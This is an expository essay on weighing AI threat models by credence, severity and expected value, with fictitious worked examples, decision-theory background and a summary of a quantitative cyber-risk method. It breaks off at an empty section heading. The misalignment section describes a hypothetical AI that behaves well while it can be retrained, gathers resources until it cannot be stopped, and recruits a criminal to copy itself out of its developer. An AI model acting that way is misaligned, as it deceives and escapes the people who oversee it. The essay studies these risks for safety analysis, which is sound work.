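# Weighing conflicting AI threat models by probability and severity

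## Why one AI capability can look both safer and more dangerous

Some researchers fear that terrorists will use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to build weapons. Others fear that AI systems will escape human control, or that economies and governments will reorganise around AI until most people have no say in them. A measure that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. For instance, training an AI system to follow instructions exactly makes it less likely to act against its owner but also more useful to an owner who wants to hurt people. Whether such training makes the world safer on balance depends on how likely each catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much the training changes its likelihood.

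A *capability* is something an AI system can do, or that people can make it do, such as following instructions exactly or finding flaws in software. A *threat model* describes who or what causes a catastrophe through AI, and by what steps. Those steps, from capability to harm, are its *pathway*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, lists what a threat model should cover when the danger comes from malicious users: what the system can do, who might abuse it, what they would do with it and how much damage would follow.

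### Three kinds of threat model

*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, a small group that wants to start an epidemic but has no virologist could ask an AI system which pathogen to choose and what to do when experiments fail. Lack of expertise used to hold such groups back, and AI could supply some of the expertise they need. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that AI is already lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites two early studies in which people planning a mock biological attack did not do significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone, as well as later evidence from AI companies that newer models do help. An attacker would also need laboratory equipment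 and practical laboratory skills, which a chatbot does not provide.

*Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a company hands most of its research to an AI system whose training left it with a goal slightly different from the one the company meant. The system behaves well while the company can still retrain it or switch it off, because either would stop it from pursuing that goal. Meanwhile it acquires money and computing power, until nobody can stop it. The usual argument for expecting this behaviour is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather them.

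One objection to the thesis is that extreme power may serve most goals no better than moderate power, especially given the drawbacks of seizing it. Another is that an AI system may act on competing habits rather than pursue a single goal to the limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power does help achieve open-ended goals, and that the habits training selects for their usefulness may well include seeking it. They consider the argument for the thesis credible but not yet established.

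A *structural catastrophe* is a disaster that arises from competition, concentrated power or institutional change, rather than solely from one malicious user or one misaligned system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because they thought that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse left too much out. They illustrate it with the railways of 1914. On one much-debated account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. This was neither an accident nor misuse, since the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. They suggest that after an avalanche, asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

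*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the structural scenario for AI. Firms replace workers with AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century; as that share falls, households lose the spending power that made firms cater to them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that have grown rich from AI can then lobby against any attempt to reverse the process, and eventually people can no longer command enough resources to protect themselves. All this could happen without any AI system rebelling, even if each one did exactly what its owner asked, so the paper argues that aligning individual systems is not sufficient.

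*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI causes job losses that leave people unable to afford to live. It places much of the remedy in how society absorbs AI and meets people's needs, rather than in the technology itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind and finds that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

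Real events would cross these divisions. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers. This would be both misalignment and misuse, which complicates any method that adds the dangers together. They also recognise a fourth area, honest mistakes by AI systems, but expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

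### Differential technological development

If technologies differ in their effect on safety, people can try to influence which ones arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for this in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a technology with large commercial value is probably impossible to ban completely, and that for the most destructive technologies a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But governments and funders have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and so perhaps over their order. Bostrom used the term *differential technological development* for the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

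Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues have since divided the technologies worth speeding up into three kinds. Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology to make it less harmful. Defensive technologies reduce the risk from a dangerous technology without changing it. Substitutes offer similar benefits at lower risk. Their version of the principle works only if someone can anticipate a technology's effects, which they think is sometimes possible.

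The policy therefore requires judging whether each technology raises or lowers risk, and informed people reach opposite conclusions. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it also gives that country more freedom to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Nielsen (2024) gives similar examples in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, including some from Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk. That list includes surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. It also includes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence would speed up the building of defences against self-replicating nanomachines, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later anyway. Nielsen objects that superintelligence makes the situation worse if it helps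 the builders of nanoweapons more than it helps the defenders.

He also wonders whether the verdict just reflects the fears of the day, since more people worried about nanotechnology in 2002 and more worry about AI now. If he is right, opinion about superintelligence changed at least as much because people weighed the dangers differently as because they learned more about the technology.

### Making AI do what its operators want

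Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the same difficulty in AI safety research. They use *alignment* in the narrow technical sense of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, but an aligned one would give whoever directs it more power than any technology offers today, and they doubt that any human can be trusted with it. A would-be dictator gets little from a misaligned AGI, because he cannot rely on it to carry out a plan with many steps.

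They think alignment doesn't make misuse easier by definition, because a system aligned with everyone's interests would have no outsiders to harm. So they examine the techniques developers actually use.

In *learning from feedback*, human raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the original model until it scores well by that prediction. In a variant known as constitutional AI, a language model supplies the ratings. Developers generally use these techniques to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, but a helpful and honest model is also better at giving a poisoner accurate instructions. Harmlessness training counteracts this, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can overwrite it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without sufficient training in helpfulness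 or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had taught it to refuse anything. People inside an AI company can misuse these techniques more directly, by using them to instil whatever behaviour they prefer.

A *corrigible* system lets people correct its goals from outside. This protects against misalignment because developers can replace a goal they discover is wrong, but anyone else who gains control of the system can use the same means to replace a good goal with a bad one. The two philosophers draw a related contrast between static alignment, where a system's goals match its operators' current goals, and dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as the operators change their minds. Dynamic alignment avoids the misalignment that static alignment can decay into, and in doing so supports longer and more elaborate schemes of misuse.

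*Agency* is roughly the extent to which a system pursues goals on its own over long periods. Less agency means less risk from misalignment, but in an AGI it would also mean more risk from misuse. A highly agentic AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the person trying to misuse it. A passive system cannot resist and depends on safeguards that people may circumvent. For systems well short of AGI, less agency may instead reduce the risk from misuse, because agents currently offer attackers more openings than plain chatbots do and can carry out a harmful task without further help.

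All this makes the trade-off plausible, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim no more than that. They examine only a few techniques and call their discussion "necessarily speculative". They also use a model without helpfulness training as their point of comparison. Companies will train for helpfulness anyway, because customers pay for it, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much misuse any *further* alignment technique would add. They suspect that some work escapes the trade-off, such as research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. Many government measures, such as mandatory risk assessments by outsiders, might well reduce both risks.

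In the structural threat model of Kulveit and colleagues, progress in alignment could hasten the displacement they fear, because an AI system that reliably follows instructions makes a better replacement for an employee.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that developers might still be right to use alignment techniques even if these inevitably made misuse more likely. It would depend on how much the techniques increased the risk of misuse and how much they reduced the risk of misalignment.

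### Automating AI research

A second conflict comes from two publications by the research organisation Forethought. In *International AI projects and differential AI development* (2026), a short working note, the philosopher William MacAskill applies Bostrom's idea to AI capabilities and calls the ability to do AI research and development "the most worrying capability". He argues that once AI can fully automate the work of improving AI, progress probably becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence that is hard to control could quickly replace systems that are easy to control. Governments would have little time to respond to the other effects of new technology, and a developer with a small lead could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. MacAskill would give an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating machine-learning research or chip design, or at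 producing other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still build other kinds of advanced AI, and governments would subsidise the most helpful, such as AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation.

Ten months earlier, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) had recommended speeding up several protective applications, including the automation of AI safety research. If safety research is automated early enough relative to research on making AI more powerful, safety techniques might keep up with the systems they have to restrain. Enough computing power might then solve problems that human researchers could not solve in time. Even a small speed-up could matter, because when AI is advancing quickly, a few months may determine whether the protective capability or the dangerous one comes first.

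Alignment research and research that makes AI models more powerful require much the same skills. Both involve designing experiments on models, writing training code and interpreting the results. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that automating research in one area may help to automate it in the other and so bring powerful AI forward. It recommends weighing the expected benefit of having a research tool earlier against the better preparation that a delay would have allowed. MacAskill similarly thinks that accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities could well be worthwhile for the sake of the helpful ones.

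So the two proposals differ in emphasis but do not strictly contradict each other. Deciding which should prevail for a given AI system would require estimating the size of the opposing effects. These effects also fall within a single threat model. The ability to do AI research could make a misalignment catastrophe less likely by producing better safety techniques, and more likely by producing stronger systems before those techniques are ready.

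### Credence, severity and expected value

People settle small questions of this type all the time. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to hide a spare key under a flowerpot. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will lock herself out this year, in which case the key would save her a £150 locksmith's bill. She also thinks there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a burglar will look under the pot, in which case she would lose about £4,000.

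Her *credence* in a claim is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. Her credence is 0.2 for the lockout and 0.005 for the burglary. *Severity* is how bad an outcome is, measured on the same scale for all the outcomes she compares, in this case pounds. The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Without the hidden key, she faces an expected loss of 0.2 × £150, or £30. With it, she faces an expected loss of 0.005 × £4,000, or £20, so by this standard hiding the key leaves her £10 better off. If she raises her credence in the burglary by half a percentage point, to 0.01, the expected loss with the hidden key doubles to £40 and she should keep the key indoors.

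One proposal for judging AI capabilities applies this arithmetic to threat models. For each model, an evaluator multiplies their credence that the model is correct by the change the capability would make to the probability of catastrophe if that model is correct, and by the severity of that catastrophe. The evaluator then adds up the results, and a negative total counts in the capability's favour. The woman with the flowerpot could look up the local burglary rate, but there is no record of past AI takeovers to consult, and people disagree even about what a credence in such a threat model means.

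## The weighted sum and what it assumes

Suppose for the moment that an evaluator has all the numbers the method needs. Write c for the credence in a threat model, Δp for the capability's effect on the probability of catastrophe and S for the severity. The capability's *net risk score* is then

net risk score = Σ (c × Δp × S)

where Σ means "add up over all the threat models".

Credence in a threat model is confidence that its pathway can lead to catastrophe, which differs from the probability that the catastrophe happens. Someone could be 90 per cent sure that AI can help terrorists start an epidemic, yet doubt that any group will ever manage it. The *conditional effect*, Δp, is how much the capability changes the probability of catastrophe on the pathway, assuming the threat model is correct. An increase from 4 to 5 per cent is one percentage point, or +0.01. If the threat model is wrong,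 the pathway cannot lead to catastrophe with or without the capability, so the formula has no term for that case. Severity can be measured in any unit that suits all the catastrophes, and deaths are adequate to start with.

Safety engineers routinely multiply likelihood by severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) borrow a definition of AI risk from that field in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*: the likelihood of harmful events combined with the severity of their outcomes. They object that most published estimates measure only what AI models can do. A model's test score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would attack, whom they would target and what else would have to go wrong.

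### A worked example

Consider a training method that makes AI models follow their operators' instructions exactly. The numbers in this example are fictitious.

| Threat model | Credence | Conditional effect | Severity (deaths) | Contribution (expected deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.3 | −2 points | 8 billion | −48 million |
| Misuse | 0.9 | +0.5 points | 50 million | +0.225 million |
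| Permanent seizure of power (structural) | 0.5 | +1 point | 8 billion (provisional) | +40 million |
| **Net risk score** | | | | **−7.775 million** |

The misalignment entry, for instance, is 0.3 × −0.02 × 8 billion. The total is negative, so the method makes the world safer by this standard. The total is an average over possible futures, not a forecast, because in most of those futures no catastrophe happens and the method saves nobody.

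The severity of 8 billion for a permanent seizure of power is provisional because the people living under it would still be alive. Using that figure assumes that permanently losing any say in the world's future is as bad as everyone dying, which many people would dispute.

Two large entries nearly cancel, so the verdict is fragile. If the evaluator raises the credence in a seizure of power from 0.5 to 0.6, that entry grows to 48 million and the total becomes +225,000. Misuse has the highest credence of the three but hardly affects the total. A misuse catastrophe would have to kill about 1.8 billion people to reverse the verdict on its own.

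The evaluator must also decide which category each catastrophe belongs in. If a small group uses obedient AI to seize power permanently, the evaluator could count that as misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do, or as structural catastrophe, if competition and weak institutions made the takeover possible. Counting it in both rows would add roughly another 40 million expected deaths and turn the total positive.

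Multiplying averages can also mislead when the quantities are correlated. Suppose the misuse entry covers two equally likely situations. In one, attackers can kill 10 million people and the training method adds 0.1 points to their chance of success; in the other, they can kill 90 million and the method adds 0.9 points. The average severity is 50 million and the average effect is 0.5 points, just as in the table. But the larger effect occurs with the larger death toll, so the correct entry is 369,000 expected deaths instead of 225,000. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects on these grounds to an estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. The estimate multiplied the expected number of catastrophes by the future years of life each would destroy. A world with more catastrophes has a shorter expected future to lose, so he thinks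 the two quantities need a joint model.

### Several threat models can be true together

The credences in the table add up to 1.7 because each answers a separate yes-or-no question, and more than one threat model can be right. AI systems may seek power against their developers' wishes in the same world in which terrorists find AI useful and competition leaves a few companies in control of governments. The total could not exceed 1 if only one threat model could be right. For example, an evaluator who is sure that a safety filter blocks 50, 70 or 90 per cent of attacks, but not sure which, must divide a total credence of 1 among the three figures and can then take a weighted average.

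Standard expected value is an average over mutually exclusive alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* formalizes this by requiring that exactly one outcome occur in every possible case. Threat models don't meet that condition, so the net risk score is not automatically an expected value.

To see when it is one, the evaluator can list every combination of correct and incorrect threat models. Three threat models give eight combinations, exactly one of which describes the world. The evaluator works out the change in expected deaths for each combination and averages the eight results, weighted by credence. The misalignment effect applies in the four combinations where the misalignment threat model is correct. Their credences sum to 0.3, so the effect contributes −48 million as before. The other entries work the same way, and the total is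 again −7.775 million.

This holds even if the threat models tend to be correct together. But it requires that each effect is the same size whichever other threat models are correct, and that deaths from different catastrophes simply add up.

Someone uneasy that the credences total 1.7 might divide each of them by 1.7. In this example the score would stay negative but shrink in size to about −4.6 million. Adding a fourth threat model would then shrink the credences in the other three further, even though discovering a new danger doesn't make the old ones less dangerous.

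### Extinction happens only once

If one attack would kill people in Europe and another would kill people in Asia, their expected deaths add up exactly, whether or not the attacks are connected. The expected deaths from two extinction threats don't add up this way, because both threats would kill the same 8 billion people.

Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the total risk is 19 per cent. If a new capability lowers one danger to 5 per cent and raises the other to 15 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 0.95 × 0.85, or 80.75 per cent, and the total risk rises to 19.25 per cent. A plain sum is 20 per cent both before and after the change. It misses the increase because it double-counts the cases in which both dangers strike, and the probability of those cases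 falls from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. With 8 billion lives at stake, the increase of 0.25 percentage points amounts to 20 million expected deaths, more than twice the net score in the worked example.

In general, for two independent risks r₁ and r₂ that change by Δr₁ and Δr₂, the total risk changes by

(1 − r₂) × Δr₁ + (1 − r₁) × Δr₂ − Δr₁ × Δr₂.

When humanity faces two dangers, reducing one is worth less if the other is more likely, since the reduction helps only if the other doesn't strike. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an extreme case in which humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance from 4 to 9 per cent gives a 3.6 per cent chance of surviving both. Raising the second from 40 to 80 per cent gives only 3.2 per cent, although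 a plain sum would rate that improvement eight times as high.

Most people's intuitions don't follow this arithmetic. In the first of their experiments, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, aiming to prevent all of them. The best division gives more to a disaster when the present chance of surviving it, divided by how much money could raise that chance, is lower. Participants favoured disasters that money could do more about, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. Nor were they maximising the sum of the survival chances, which would have meant putting everything into the disaster where money achieved most.

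In an online discussion of the study, Elga emphasised its practical advice to show decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce total risk, instead of one intervention at a time. A reader replied that adding risks works well enough when each is below about 10 per cent, and Elga largely agreed. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 90 and 99 per cent, the same small improvement is worth 10 per cent more on the riskier one. If the chances are 80 and 99 per cent, it is worth about 24 per cent more.

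A correction of that size is harmless when all the effects point the same way, but it can matter a great deal when large effects nearly cancel, as in the worked example. Once the credences are included, the training method changes the probability of extinction through misalignment by −0.6 points and that of a permanent seizure of power by +0.5 points. Suppose both dangers stood at 10 per cent beforehand, are independent, and together can count for no more than 8 billion deaths. The method then saves about 7 million expected lives, against 8 million by plain addition. If misalignment instead stood at 5 per cent and seizure of power at 25 per cent, with the same credences, effects and severities, the method would lose about 2.2 million expected lives.

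These background dangers matter even more to anyone who counts future generations in the severity of extinction. The estimate that Thorstad criticises came from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by one per cent of its level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and on one of their models each year of life saved would cost between $18 and $50. Thorstad recalculated the cost with other causes of extinction included. If the total extinction risk is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because humanity would probably die out from something else before long even if it survived a pandemic. If the total risk is 1 per cent a century, the original figures still hold.

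All these calculations assume the dangers are independent. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers for routinely treating them as almost independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which one is biggest. Two 10 per cent risks give a total of 20 per cent if they can never occur together and 10 per cent if they always do. In the second case, halving one of them does not reduce the total. AI threat models share causes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a race between companies or states to increase every kind of AI risk, since it rewards whoever spends least time on safety.

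For this reason Touzet and colleagues reject methods that simply add up the probabilities of separate failures. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each arrow shows how the probability of one event depends on another. It could show, for example, how the risk of a cyberattack depends jointly on the AI model, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. Another is a copula, a function that describes how strongly several risks are linked without changing the probability of each. With either method, someone has to judge which arrows to draw or which copula to use, and Touzet and colleagues concede that it can be hard to check the diagram or choose the right function.

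### When misuse requires control

Misalignment and misuse are more closely connected than a shared cause alone would make them, because a would-be dictator cannot rely on an AI system that nobody controls. To a first approximation, then, catastrophic misuse happens only if people can control AI, and AI takeover happens only if they can't.

Let q be the probability that people can control advanced AI. If they can, there is a chance u of a misuse catastrophe with severity S_u. If they cannot, there is a chance t of a takeover with severity S_t. The expected harm is

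q × u × S_u + (1 − q) × t × S_t.

A capability that raises q by an amount d moves that much probability from the uncontrollable case to the controllable one. It therefore changes expected harm by

d × (u × S_u − t × S_t).

The sign of this expression does not depend on d. Controllability is worth having if an uncontrollable AI would do more expected harm than people would do with a controllable one. How much the capability improves control affects only the size of the gain or loss, and how likely control was to begin with makes no difference.

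The effects in the worked example fit this pattern if d is 0.1, t is 0.2 and u is 0.05. The method then lowers the chance of takeover by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 points, and raises the chance of misuse by 0.1 × 0.05, or half a point. If the evaluator takes both threat models as certain, the change is −159.75 million expected deaths. Because takeover is 160 times as severe as misuse, u would have to be more than 160 times t to reverse the sign, which is impossible when t is 0.2 because u cannot exceed 1.

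This result changes quickly with severity. If the misuse is a permanent dictatorship, and the evaluator counts it as equal to 8 billion deaths, the comparison is between u and t. At a u of 0.05, making AI controllable still saves 120 million expected lives, but at 0.25 it loses 40 million. An evaluator who estimates the two effects separately may miss that they come from the same shift. They may then pair a large reduction in takeover with a negligible increase in misuse without noticing that this assumes the people in charge are unlikely to misuse AI.

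In practice, control and alignment both come in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a bad middle case in which an AI system is obedient enough for someone to use it for a single catastrophic act, but not aligned well enough to rule out a takeover. A training method that moves AI from uncontrollable to this middle state adds misuse risk and removes little takeover risk. They also describe a possible good middle case, with enough alignment to prevent takeover but not enough to make catastrophic misuse likely. A more realistic formula would give each degree of control its own values of u and t.

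The values of u and t are not fixed either. The two philosophers expect social conditions to influence misuse more than a sudden takeover. Whether someone misuses AI depends on who has access, what else they have and who is watching them, whereas an AI system powerful enough to overthrow humanity would, by assumption, be beyond such restraints. A government that monitors dangerous uses could therefore make controllability more valuable by lowering u. Unreliable alignment methods could make it less valuable by raising u, if they gave people a false sense of safety and made them careless about misuse.

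### The choice of baseline

Every conditional effect compares a world with the capability to a world without it, and "without it" can mean several things. A government that can ban a training method everywhere may compare the method's use with its absence. A company usually can't make that comparison, because if it holds back, a competitor may release the same method next year or a worse one next month.

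Suppose a competitor will release the same method one year later whatever the company does, so the company's choice affects only that year. If a tenth of every effect in the worked example falls within that year, the score shrinks from −7.775 million to −777,500. But if no AI system will be capable of a takeover until after the competitor's release, the company prevents no takeovers by going first, while the extra year still gives other people time to misuse the method or seize power with it. The misalignment entry falls to zero and the score becomes about +4 million. The government and the company can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same method without either making a mistake.

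Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, measure every gain and loss against one fixed baseline, and the net risk score needs one too. Otherwise, an evaluator could credit the method with preventing takeovers that would happen if nobody developed it, then excuse its contribution to a seizure of power because a competitor would have supplied the method anyway. This compares the method with two different worlds and makes it look safer than it would in a comparison with either one alone.

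The starting level of risk also matters when someone reports an effect as a proportion. Thorstad notes that a 20 per cent reduction may be relative, as when a risk falls from 10 to 8 per cent, or absolute, as when it falls from 30 to 10 per cent. The formula requires absolute changes. If engineers report that the training method cuts the chance of takeover by a fifth, the effect is −2 percentage points from a starting chance of 10 per cent, but −1 point from 5 per cent. Using −1 point in the worked example halves the misalignment entry to −24 million and makes the total +16.225 million. Touzet and colleagues point out that good data on the level of risk without AI's help are often missing, even for dangers that existed before AI.

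Decision theorists also disagree about what it means to suppose that someone makes a choice. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the rest of the world. If a company's competitors have similar engineers and incentives, its decision to build a capability is a sign that they are deciding to build it too. An evidential evaluator therefore compares a world where many companies build it with one where few do. Causal decision theory counts only the consequences of the choice. If the company cannot influence its competitors, a causal evaluator assumes they behave the same way whether or not it builds the capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both views, which agree whenever the choice carries no information about circumstances outside the chooser's control.

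### The case for adding up

One argument for maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. If a gambler plays the same game thousands of times, the average gain per round will almost certainly be close to the expected value. This is a weak reason for using the net risk score, because it assumes many similar and independent rounds, and there can be no further rounds after an extinction.

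A better argument starts from consistency and uses *utility*, a number that measures how desirable an outcome is for a particular person. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing among lotteries with known odds, and set four conditions on that person's preferences. This account follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.

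*Completeness* means that the person can compare any two lotteries. *Transitivity* means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the lottery they started with and less money.

*Continuity* means that, however bad an outcome is, a person would accept some gamble that includes it if its probability were small enough. Most people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, accepting a small risk of death, even though few think they would risk their lives for $10.

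*Independence* means that if two lotteries offer the same chance of the same prize, that shared chance should not affect which lottery a person chooses.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four conditions ranks lotteries as though multiplying each prize's utility by its probability and adding the results. The adding comes from the independence condition, because a prize can contribute separately to the total only if its value does not depend on what else the person might have won.

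Many people violate independence in an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Offered either $2,400 for certain or a lottery in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing, they take the certain sum. Offered either a lottery in which 34 tickets out of 100 pay $2,400 or one in which 33 pay $2,500, and the rest pay nothing, they choose the larger prize. The only difference between the two choices is that 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. No set of utilities fits both decisions. People may be making a mistake, or it may be reasonable to care about losing a sum they could have had for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such aversion to risk among four major challenges to expected utility, alongside unbounded value, goods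 that resist comparison, and imprecise probabilities.

The independence axiom concerns choices in which a person will receive exactly one of several prizes. Applied to AI, it supports adding across complete alternative futures, only one of which will happen. It gives no reason to add the harms of two catastrophes within the same future, so it cannot fix the double counting of extinctions.

Threat models also don't come with known odds, as lotteries do. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with unknown odds by deriving a person's probabilities from their preferences. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, they presumably think rain is more likely. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his conditions acts as though they were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

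His theorem requires preferences over some strange options, because it assumes that for any outcome there is an act that produces it whatever the state of the world. Critics have asked what act could bring total bliss to everyone in a world where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Someone evaluating AI would need preferences about similar impossibilities, such as an act that leaves everyone alive and free after an AI system has killed them all.

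One of Savage's conditions is also plausible only if a person's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states of the world. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, "I live to 80" cannot be one of these states, because smoking makes it less likely. Similarly, "an AI takeover occurs" cannot be a state for a company deciding whether to build a capability that changes the chance of takeover. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem by using probabilities conditional on the act. The net risk score fits his theory more naturally, because Δp is a difference between two such probabilities. A drawback of his theory is that a person's preferences no longer determine a unique set of probabilities.

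These theorems show that a person with consistent preferences acts as though maximising some utility function, but they don't determine which one, so they don't require every death in a catastrophe to count the same. The worked example treats 8 billion deaths as 160 times as bad as 50 million. Someone who thought them 1,000 times as bad, because extinction would also end human history, could satisfy every condition of the theorems, and so could someone who thought them only ten times as bad. Beckstead and Thomas treat expected value theory as a special case of expected utility theory. On one understanding, expected value theory relies on independent facts about how much better one outcome is than another. On another, which they associate with the philosopher John Broome, "how much better?" is at best ambiguous until a theory of choice under uncertainty gives it a meaning.

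*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses the fear that RHIC, a particle collider in the United States, might destroy the Earth. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. The paper argues that rational people are normally averse to risk, so this gamble is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, and possibly much worse. The physicist Alvaro de Rujula, who had led a panel on the collider's safety, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population at all. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot settle this disagreement, because it allows a utility that falls faster with each additional death, which would make the gamble worse than 120 certain deaths.

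Utilities in these theorems also describe one person at a time. Two evaluators who would accept exactly the same gambles may still disagree about how terrible a permanent dictatorship would be. One may think the possible futures range from splendid to unbearable, while the other thinks they range from mediocre to rather bad. A committee that wants a single score therefore needs a further principle for combining its members' values, and so does anyone who adds up losses across the people a catastrophe would harm.

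## Estimating how much a capability changes each risk

The worked example used fictitious effects. For a real capability, someone has to estimate how much it changes the chance of a catastrophe, and direct measurements are rare. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step procedure that borrows from industries such as nuclear power and finance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for cyberattacks, the only risk on which the procedure has been tested in depth. Both papers come largely from the research organisation SaferAI.

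### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

The researchers first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they discard the unrealistic ones and favour those that are common or that AI seems likely to change. They keep nine for cyberattacks, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In one, criminals attack small firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

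Next they turn each scenario into a *risk model*, which is a threat model with a number for every part. It has four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps worked. For example, an attack whose three steps have chances of 50, 40 and 20 per cent succeeds 4 per cent of the time. Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge, but it can leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole.

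The third step is to estimate these factors for a *baseline* world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. The harm that AI adds to this baseline is the *marginal risk*. The baseline estimates come from historical records, case studies and expert review. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three.

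The fourth step is the first to account for AI. Nobody can directly observe how much a new AI model would raise criminals' success rate, so the researchers use *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. For cyberattacks, they chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

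In the fifth step, experts estimate how test performance translates into real-world risk. For a given test task, they imagine an AI model that can solve it but nothing harder, and estimate, for instance, how likely criminals with that model would be to get into a small firm's network. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve from test scores to risk, on which an evaluator can later place new models.

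Finally, a computer combines the estimates by drawing a value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplying the values. Repeating this many times with different draws and experts produces a spread of possible annual losses.

Because the factors multiply, small changes compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each attack 50 small firms a year, succeed 4 per cent of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI brings in 20 more groups, lets each attack 60 firms, and raises the success rate to 5 per cent and the damage to $550,000, the loss almost doubles to $198 million, though no factor rose by more than a quarter.

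The marginal risk of $98 million corresponds to Δp × S in the net risk score. It already includes severity, so multiplying it by severity again would count the damage twice. The evaluator still has to multiply it by the credence in the threat model, which is close to 1 for ordinary cybercrime.

### What the cyber study found

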